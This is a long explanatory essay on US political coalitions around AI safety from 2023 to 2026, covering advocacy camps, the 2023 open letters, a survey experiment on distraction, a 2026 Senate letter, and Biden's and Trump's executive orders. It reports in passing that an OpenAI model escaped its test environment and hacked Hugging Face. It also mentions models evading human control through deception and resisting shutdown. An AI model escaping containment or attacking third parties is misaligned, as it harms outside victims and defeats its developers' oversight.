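# The Political Coalitions Behind AI Safety in the United States

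## The groups that worry about AI and what each wants

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of national politics in the United States after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of the argument is about how far government should control the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The people who want more control include computer scientists who fear that humans could lose control of advanced AI, teachers' unions, evangelical pastors, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Together they have stopped measures that the industry wanted. They have found it much harder to agree on a federal law of their own, and the Senate was still drafting one in September 2026.

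An early essay on these divisions, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, counted three camps. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts six and reports that they disagree about what "safety" means. Some use the word to mean preventing human extinction, while others mean preventing discrimination or protecting children. Technology investors, by Gage's account, see it as cover for big companies that want to write their own rules.

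### Who they are and what they fear

AI safety advocates are people and groups whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Hostile critics often call them "doomers." Many came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with one's resources. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, traces that movement to Oxford in the 2010s. Frazier also notes that several members of the AI safety community build AI for a living, which is unusual in a movement that warns against a technology. Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* that by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were themselves calling for a slower pace. Advocates disagree about how far to go. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, wants to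 shut down frontier development. Anthropic wants to keep building under binding rules, and Gage finds that some advocates call the company hypocritical while others put their hopes in it.

Progressive critics are left-leaning researchers, unions and consumer groups who focus on present harms and the power of technology companies. Their typical concerns include surveillance and the working conditions of people who prepare data for AI systems, according to *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024). When it was published, these critics and the safety camp were still feuding over whether talk of extinction distracts from such harms. The critics have reason to distrust the companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group in this camp, points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential and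 within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision. The boundary with the safety camp has since blurred. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, and Basu reports that violators would face up to 20 years in prison.

National security officials worry about what adversaries could do with AI. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the director of the National Security Agency and other security officials a role in AI policy. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, attributes the order to the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws. It considers the order inconsistent because the first section credits American success to light regulation. China hawks overlap with these officials but see AI mainly as a contest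 that the United States must win against China. They therefore want to restrict what China can buy, above all advanced chips, and resist anything that slows American companies. For this reason, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats national security as a risky argument for regulation, because it tends to speed up development. Competition also affects voters' views. In a Politico poll that Goddard (2026) summarized in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind.

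The populist right consists of conservatives, such as Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who distrust large technology companies. A group that Bannon leads wants mandatory testing and government approval before developers deploy dangerous frontier models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All*. Religious conservatives also object that God made humans in his image and nothing should supersede them. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, calls "man's place in the cosmos" the crux on the right. Some believers take a milder position, including ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 that they wanted AI to accelerate, but responsibly.

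It is uncertain how many Republican voters these activists speak for. Humans First, chaired by Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer, protests against data centers in the name of Trump's base. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that conservative outlets disavow the group and that people familiar with the administration say it has no influence there.

Child-safety groups want to protect minors from chatbots that exploit them or deepen a mental health crisis. Several ask for a legal duty of care and for age checks. Their support for age checks puts them at odds with civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which Gage lists among those who see the checks as an identity checkpoint on the internet. Child-safety groups have won much of what they have through state law. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that she fought a proposed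 federal ban on state AI laws because it would undo child protections that her legislature had just passed.

Family organizations on the right have taken up this cause too, though observers disagree about where one of their groups stands. In March 2026 the Family Policy Alliance, the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and others launched Alliance for a Better Future. It planned to spend at least eight figures that year against what its chief executive called "regulatory and legal amnesty" for AI companies, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Gage nevertheless classifies it as a pro-AI group and an ally of the investors' political network. That label fits poorly with the rest of the record, since the Institute for Family Studies signed a September letter in which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups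 asked the Senate for binding safety standards, and Mike Rogers, a Michigan Senate candidate whom the Alliance supported, had said development must slow down.

Unions are the most divided of these groups. The building trades want the construction jobs that data centers bring, Gage reports, while the actors' and writers' unions are fighting for consent and payment when companies train AI on their members' work. Two organizations of teachers and professors finance election campaigning against the industry. The AFL-CIO, the national union federation, has not gotten these unions to agree on a single position. They are more united in defending state protections. Unions joined consumer advocates in opposing a June 2026 bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

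None of these groups publishes the conditions under which it would abandon its allies, so those in the last column below are inferred from what each group has refused and what would hurt its members most.

| Group | Main fear | Preferred policy | Institutional base | Likely breaking point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety advocates and company insiders | Loss of human control over advanced AI, or another catastrophe | Binding standards and independent testing for frontier models; for some, a halt | Research nonprofits, effective altruist donors, AI company staff | A deal that leaves frontier safety voluntary |
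| Progressive critics | Corporate power, surveillance, discrimination | Audits, liability, antitrust action; for some, a pause on data centers | Consumer groups, universities, the left of the Democratic Party | Rules that AI companies write for themselves |
| National security officials and China hawks | AI in hostile hands; a Chinese lead | Government testing; limits on chip exports | Security agencies, defense think tanks, congressional committees | A slowdown that binds American companies alone |
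| Populist right and religious conservatives | Rule by technology billionaires; machines in the place of humans | Government approval before release; strong state powers | Bannon's *War Room* program, churches, family policy groups | Federal override of state laws |
| Unions | Lost jobs; unpaid use of members' work | Job protections, consent and pay | National unions and state federations | Loss of state protections; for the building trades, a halt to construction |
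| Child-safety groups | Chatbots that harm minors | Duty of care, age checks | Parents' groups, child advocacy nonprofits, state legislatures | Override of state child-protection laws |

### The opponents

The other side includes venture capital investors such as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, free-market conservatives, and some AI companies, including Meta. President Trump and his former AI adviser David Sacks support them. The AI industry is divided, and Anthropic and these investors fund rival super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

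Their best argument is that nobody yet knows which dangers are real, and that rules based on guesses impose costs that large companies can pay and startups cannot, so the law protects the companies it was meant to restrain. They also argue that fifty separate state codes multiply those costs, delay the benefits of AI and give China, which American law does not bind, time to catch up.

Mehlman and Perault (2024) set out the worry about startups in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*. Perault heads AI policy at Andreessen's firm, but the worry extends well beyond investors. A British parliamentary report cited both the firm and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, as warning that large companies might capture their regulators. Sacks also argues, according to Basu, that companies can slow themselves down if they find the pace too fast. This argument is weaker,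 because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors and the danger it feared remains.

The opponents' money and access help them most on issues that few voters notice. Leicht, who writes on AI politics, observes that investors on the right could get their way on cryptocurrency because hardly anyone else in the Republican coalition cared. AI affects jobs and children, issues on which these investors face groups with more votes.

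### How a rule becomes law

A president can direct federal agencies by executive order without asking Congress. The order can use only powers the president already has, and a successor can revoke it at once, as Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's order on AI. A statute stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. A bill becomes a statute if both houses of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each house vote to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but certain budget bills can pass by simple majority.

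Even people who agree about the danger disagree about whether Congress or the president should act. Senator Sanders and Bannon both warned of catastrophe at an event in Washington on September 15, 2026. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reported that Sanders wanted Congress to act, whereas Bannon preferred an order from Trump because, he argued, legislation would take a long time.

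States may pass their own AI laws unless federal law overrides them, which lawyers call preemption. The June 2026 bill that angered the unions, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed to preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Congress can also set a federal floor, a national minimum standard that lets states adopt stricter rules. A president can put pressure on states, as Trump did in December 2025 when he ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, wrote that the order "neutered" the states. That overstates the order's effect, since a state law binds companies until Congress preempts it or a court sets it aside. But the threat of a lawsuit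 may well deter a legislature from passing another.

### Blocking and governing coalitions

A blocking coalition agrees on what to stop but need not agree on what to enact. A governing coalition agrees on a specific law and can pass and defend it. To see how much the two can differ, suppose there are five groups and a bill passes only if four accept it.

- Bill A cancels state AI laws for ten years and adds no federal rules.
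- Bill B lets a federal agency test frontier models and block unsafe ones, and it also cancels state AI laws.
- Bill C pauses frontier development and data center construction, and leaves state laws alone.

| Group | Bill A | Bill B | Bill C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety advocates | No | Yes | Yes |
| Progressive critics | No | No | Yes |
| China hawks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Populist right | No | No | Yes |
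| Unions | No | No | No |
| Total in favor | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The four groups other than the China hawks all reject Bill A. They defeat it easily because they don't have to agree on their reasons, but they cannot agree on a bill to pass. Bill B fails because three of them rely on state law, and Bill C fails because the unions will not give up construction jobs. The only way forward is to redraft a bill, and all four groups might accept Bill C if its sponsors replaced the pause with the testing rules from Bill B.

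In the September letter to the Senate, groups including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media asked for something close to that redraft: mandatory standards set by government, independent audits, and a federal floor that preserves state authority. Two years earlier, Arnold and Toner had listed independent auditing among the measures that both safety and ethics advocates could support.

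The redraft would be harder to pass in Congress than the example suggests. Advocacy groups don't vote there, and 41 senators can block most bills. Supporters need 60 senators, a House majority and a president who will sign. Groups' positions also depend on the exact terms. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft much like Bill B. AI safety advocates accept that deal in the example, but several of their organizations signed the September letter, which opposes trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Those organizations would accept the deal only if they judged its federal rules strong enough.

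### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies complicate these alliances, because a rule that reduces a danger may also raise some company's profits. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains the pattern using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors must close. Regulators like them too, because they are easy to administer. Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had been surprised to find industries defending costly rules that he expected them to hate.

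Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* made the stronger claim that social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter demand it. The Baptists give the public a reason for the regulation and monitor its enforcement. The bootleggers put money into politics and care about details the Baptists may overlook. A bootlegger would oppose a ban on Sunday drinking, for instance, because he wants fewer sellers but just as many drinkers. Yandle's best case is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did eastern producers of dirty coal, because their western rivals lost the advantage of a cleaner product.

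Vice President JD Vance and Sacks have both accused AI companies that ask for regulation of seeking regulatory capture. Sacks called their warnings a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering," according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A license that only a company with a large legal staff could obtain would fit Yandle's theory well, and Mehlman and Perault note that Altman suggested a new federal AI agency in 2023. His later lobbying against a safety provision fits less well, unless that provision offered OpenAI no advantage. The theory can accommodate either behavior because it holds that companies, as "bootleggers," back only the rules that profit them, so the accusation is easy to make and hard to refute. Even if companies would profit from regulation, safety advocates could still be right about the risks.

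The opponents also include both people with a financial interest and sincere believers. Investors who would gain from ending state AI laws appeal to American strength against China, a cause that many China hawks sincerely support. Even Anthropic, which pays for campaigns in favor of regulation, has used this language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes its leadership arguing that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries.

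## Progressive critics and AI safety advocates: from quarrel to joint letters

In 2023 AI safety advocates and progressive critics both wanted government to restrain AI companies, but they spent much of the year attacking each other. By September 2026 groups from both camps were signing the same letter to the Senate. They still disagreed about extinction risk, but they had found demands that each side could support for its own reasons.

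### The statements of 2023

The quarrel began in March 2023 with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the halt if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed it, and the number of signers eventually passed 30,000, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024). The laboratories kept training. The letter's other requests drew less notice, including new regulators, outside audits, watermarks on AI-generated media and liability for harm.

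To support its claim that AI could endanger society, the letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a 2021 paper about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Within days, four of the paper's authors objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with the letter about watermarks and that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide AI's future, but they called its warnings about "powerful digital minds" hype. In their view, the letter left out what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products put out, and they wanted a say for people AI already affects, such as gig workers, artists and immigrants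 under automated border surveillance.

Margaret Mitchell, another of the four, told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. Reuters noted in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Mitchell also said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy, and the organizers kept it short so that experts who disagreed about much else could sign. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Those names gave the critics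 their best evidence, because both men ran companies that might create the danger they were warning about.

### The progressive objection

The progressive case against campaigning on extinction rests on three claims about what such talk does.

1. **Distraction:** it draws attention and money away from harms that AI is already causing.
2. **Advertising:** it sells the product, because a machine that could end humanity must be very powerful.
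3. **Capture:** it lets companies write the rules, because the people who build the machine seem to understand the danger best.

If these claims are true, a consumer group that repeats the warning helps the companies it wants to restrain. Many critics also think the danger is not real, but that requires a separate argument, because none of these claims implies it.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assessed a similar version of this case in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and judged it largely unsupported. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is partly a reply from the side being criticized.

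They answer the charge of distraction by saying that politicians kept working on present harms even as talk of extinction increased. President Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They concede that work on present harms sometimes does compete with work on catastrophic risk. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

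Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives good reasons to reject the crude version of the advertising claim, that executives invent the danger to raise the value of their companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the danger in 2013, before he worked in the industry.

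Richard Seymour makes a more careful version of the claim in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepts that the insiders who give these warnings are sincere, but argues that the warnings attract capital anyway, because a technology able to destroy everyone looks worth a huge share of society's resources. Alexander's evidence about sincerity doesn't answer this argument. Swoboda and colleagues come closer to answering it. They note that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but argue that ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. That is plausible, but nobody in the dispute has measured how much investment the warnings attracted. Even if they attracted a lot, a strict law would still restrain the companies that received it.

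The most serious charge is regulatory capture, though critics use the term for two opposite things. David Sacks and other investors mean strict rules that shut out smaller rivals, while Timnit Gebru, who led the writing of the 2023 reply, means hardly any rules. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that executives market their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves and escape liability under existing law.

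Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives dominate policy debates in most industries. Tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down the dangers of their products, so money explains executives' influence better than talk of extinction does. This shows that companies don't need extinction talk to gain influence, but such talk could still help them. Safety advocates had no good answer to this in May 2023, because they had published a warning that had company signatures but proposed no rules. Their best answer was to demand rules that companies would neither write nor enforce.

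### Testing the distraction claim

Only the distraction claim has had a direct experimental test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

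The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. For consistency, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

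If extinction talk crowds out other worries, people who read the extinction headlines should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
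| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* (Study 1) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and mostly left concern about immediate harms unchanged or raised it slightly. One result in Study 2 favored the critics. Extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points, though this narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The larger Study 3 did not replicate the result. Calculating from its reported p-value gives a maximum plausible drop of about 0.2 points, which is small on a ten-point scale. But the studies differed in more than size, since half the participants in Study 2 were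 British and every participant in it rated only one statement of each kind instead of all of them. In Study 3, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and thought those harms were more likely.

So a few alarming headlines probably do not make the public care less about bias or lost jobs. It is still unclear what years of such coverage would do, or whether the dangers compete for institutions' time and money, which is the part of the objection that matters most to advocacy groups. Participants scored each danger separately, so they could rate both highly, but a Senate committee has time for only so many hearings, and a foundation cannot give the same dollar to two groups. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, notes the same limit and lists agenda-setting, funding,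 expertise and regulators' attention as unsettled.

As evidence about institutions, Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that donors were still funding AI ethics organizations and that public interest in the field had held steady or grown. But funding might have grown faster without a rival cause. A proper test would compare grants and committee time before and after spring 2023 and estimate what would have happened otherwise.

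### From common opponents to a common letter

Some groups began to cooperate early. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organization, issued a joint letter proposing three US policies against "both present harms and emerging threats," according to the institute's *FLI Open Letters*. Arnold and Toner later thought that, besides audits, both camps could support public tracking of AI incidents, more technical staff in government and clear liability for developers. They also pointed out that the camps shared an opponent, because a manifesto popular among Silicon Valley investors had put both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy." In 2025 the campaign to ban state AI laws threatened both camps.

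Specialists' fears also did not closely follow the old division between present and future harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to name the three kinds of risk that most concerned them through 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. These leading risks included concerns from both camps.

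In the summer of 2026, AI models did some of what safety advocates had warned about. In July an OpenAI model escaped its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police, and OpenAI did not learn about it until a week after it happened. A model acting outside its developer's control was now a present harm with a victim, regardless of one's views on extinction.

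Civil rights groups soon cited these incidents in their own arguments. On September 14 nine civil rights, housing and consumer organizations wrote to Senate leaders opposing part of a digital assets bill that would let financial firms test AI while exempt from laws such as those on fair lending. Their main concern was discrimination, and they cited research in which leading chatbots steered Black homebuyers toward areas with fewer economic opportunities. But they also argued that models which break out of test environments are a reason to keep the rules in force during tests. In 2023 the *Stochastic Parrots* authors had treated loss of control as a distraction from discrimination, but this letter used it to defend laws against discrimination.

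Two days later, twenty organizations and five individuals sent the broader letter to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. Senators were then discussing a legal duty for developers to prevent catastrophic harm, as Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). At least seven of the organizations work mainly on AI safety, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute. About nine are consumer, democracy or technology watchdogs, including Public Citizen, Common Cause and Consumer Reports. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, also signed.

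The signers made three demands, which they called the minimum they would expect of any federal law. They wanted the government, not companies, to set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. They wanted independent auditors to examine models and their development, and companies should not be able to refuse. They also wanted Congress to set a federal floor and leave states free to go further.

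Both sides compromised. The watchdogs endorsed the statement that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity," and the Future of Life Institute signed a letter that did not ask for a pause. In return, both got a direct answer to the charge of capture, since companies would neither write the standards nor decide whether to be audited. The demand about states would also protect state laws that address present harms.

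The table compares what the signers requested with the demands of 2023.

| Demand | Pause letter, March 2023 | *Stochastic Parrots* authors, March 2023 | Letter to the Senate, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation by government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halt to training the largest models | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | Yes |
| Company responsibility for harm | Yes | Yes | No |
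| Labels on AI-generated media | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disclosure of training data | No | Yes | No |
| Protection of workers from exploitation | No | Yes | No |
| Room for stricter state laws | No | No | Yes |

The 2026 letter leaves out liability and labeling, even though both sides had wanted them in 2023. This is probably because the signers were trying to improve a Senate proposal about frontier models and kept to what would fit in it. They mentioned protections for whistleblowers and for children who use chatbots only as further measures that deserve attention, and they did not mention discrimination or the treatment of workers. On substance, then, the progressive signers moved further than the safety advocates, who gave up a pause that they had little chance of winning.

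The list of signers includes no unions or AI companies. Of the nine groups that had written about fair lending two days earlier, only Common Cause signed. Neither the AI Now Institute nor the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Gebru works, is on the list. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed as an individual, but his organization did not. The absent groups may have refused, or they may not have been asked. Still, the coalition had not yet brought in the organizations that represent workers or the people most exposed to biased systems.

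### The disagreement that remains

The progressive signers still distrusted the companies. A month earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other firms had issued their own warning. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accused them of fighting the safeguards that such a warning called for. For a group with that view, the case for binding standards depends on how companies behave, and it would hold even if AI posed no risk of extinction.

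Left-wing writers split over AI risk in the same week that the coalition wrote to the Senate. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation, a position close to that of Bernie Sanders, who wanted to ban superintelligence. On the same day, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued in *The Intercept* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts from the harms of data centers and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* left the question of extinction open and asked why private companies should hold such power. This last position is the easiest for a coalition to accept, because it supports public control whether or not the extinction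 risk is real.

Seymour also argues that the risk itself is a confusion. He writes that a language model is a fixed function with no more goals than a thermostat. In his view, researchers who say that a model "wants" to avoid being switched off are describing a regular pattern in its output and then treating the description as a cause. His point about language is fair, but a model that regularly breaks out of its test environment does the same damage whether or not it has anything like a goal. Seymour would need to show that such patterns cannot grow into something worse as models gain abilities, and he cannot show that by arguing about what the word "goal" means.

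Roger McNamee, a former investor in Google and Facebook who now campaigns against the industry, rejects extinction risk but still wants to hold AI companies to account. In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, McNamee (2026) argues that the industry talked of extinction to make AI seem inevitable and to escape responsibility for its harms. Those harms, he says, include chatbots that assisted suicides, the taking of copyrighted work, damage to young people's thinking and, above all, a financial bubble that could bring down the wider economy. He also believes that language models make errors nobody can fix and may be a dead end.

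McNamee's list includes the attack on Hugging Face, which he sees as negligence, and possibly a felony, by a company that should answer for it under existing hacking laws. The signers of the September letter read the summer's incidents as a warning about more capable models and asked for examinations before release. The two remedies are compatible, but McNamee's gives Congress no reason to create an agency that tests frontier models. If he is right about the technology, such an agency would spend its budget on a danger that never materializes. Safety advocates worry that prosecution can come only after the damage is done, which would be too late for the harm they fear most.

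Progressive groups meanwhile raised the issue in the midterm elections. In October, Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, 2026).

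## Testing AI models by executive order, 2023 to 2026

While AI safety advocates and progressive critics argued in public in 2023, researchers who feared a catastrophe were already advising the federal government. They talked to officials more about weapons, hackers and military technology than about extinction. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked that order, but in 2026 his administration expanded government testing, which was mostly voluntary, in response to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

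### Experts, donors and fellows

Few officials in 2023 had staff who understood frontier models. Think tanks and fellowships supplied such people, and much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance. (It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.)

In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that the foundation, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was funding more than a dozen fellows to work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In December he reported that the foundation had given more than $15 million that year to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that has advised the military since the 1940s, and that RAND staff had helped draft parts of Biden's order, including the reporting duty.

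RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House. People with that background could express worries about AI in terms that agencies already used. An agency can do little with a forecast about superintelligence, but it has offices and budgets to examine whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen.

Critics quoted by Politico thought one couple's fortune had undue influence over which dangers Congress heard about, and that it directed attention to speculative catastrophes over harms such as bias. They also suspected regulatory capture, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and one of Open Philanthropy's leaders was married to Anthropic's president.

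Horizon replied that it promotes no policy agenda. RAND confirmed that its staff had contributed to the order and defended their analysis as independent. In a recording that Politico obtained, a RAND researcher told colleagues that security agencies were themselves worried about catastrophic risk and had asked for the work.

The articles established that the network had access and that RAND, which was part of it, helped draft the order. They did not show that donors dictated the advice or that the order favored companies with ties to them. The order's reporting requirement applied to developers of the largest models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside funding for congressional staff is not new, as scientific societies have sponsored fellows in Congress since the 1970s.

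The complaint about concentration is stronger, because an official whose experts all depend on one donor may never hear the best objections to their advice. In December 2023, leaders of both parties on the House science committee raised a similar concern with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. They warned that AI safety researchers often cited one another and that their work lacked outside review.

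### What Biden's order required

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required reports from companies developing a "dual-use foundation model." The order defined this as a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. "Dual-use" is the export-law term for goods with both civilian and military applications. The order's three examples of such threats were helping people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last is the fear that most distinguishes AI safety advocates, and the order listed it as one security threat among several.

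Companies had to tell the government when they were training or planning to train such a model, and how they protected the work from theft and sabotage. They had to report who held the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. These were only reporting requirements, so a company could still release a model that did badly in its own tests.

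Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so the order based the reporting duty on computing power until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company with 25,000 advanced chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would reach that threshold in about 116 days. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4 took roughly a fifth of that many operations, so the duty applied mainly to models that companies had yet to build. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mostly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters themselves.

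A computing threshold is easy to check in advance and exempts startups. But it becomes less useful over time, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents steer industry for national defense and demand information from companies. Using it made the reporting requirement binding without a new vote in Congress. Many Republicans objected that a law about wartime production gave the president no authority to supervise software. The Commerce Department began demanding reports in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports that September, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

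The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at Biden's direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Daily Signal, 2026). The institute was part of NIST. No statute established it, and it could examine a model before release only if the developer agreed.

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, access to major models before and after release. The agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute was also short of money. A 2024 spending bill included up to $10 million for it, according to Goldman's *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026), at a time when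 many NIST buildings were in poor repair.

### Repeal and a new name

In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending the only federal requirement to report on frontier models after less than fifteen months. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

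The AI Safety Institute survived, though its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

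The institute had never set binding standards, and Lutnick kept its voluntary agreements with developers. The larger change was in testing, where CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The new mission left out evasion of human control, which Biden's order had listed beside such dangers. CAISI also gained two jobs, checking foreign models for hidden back doors and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies.

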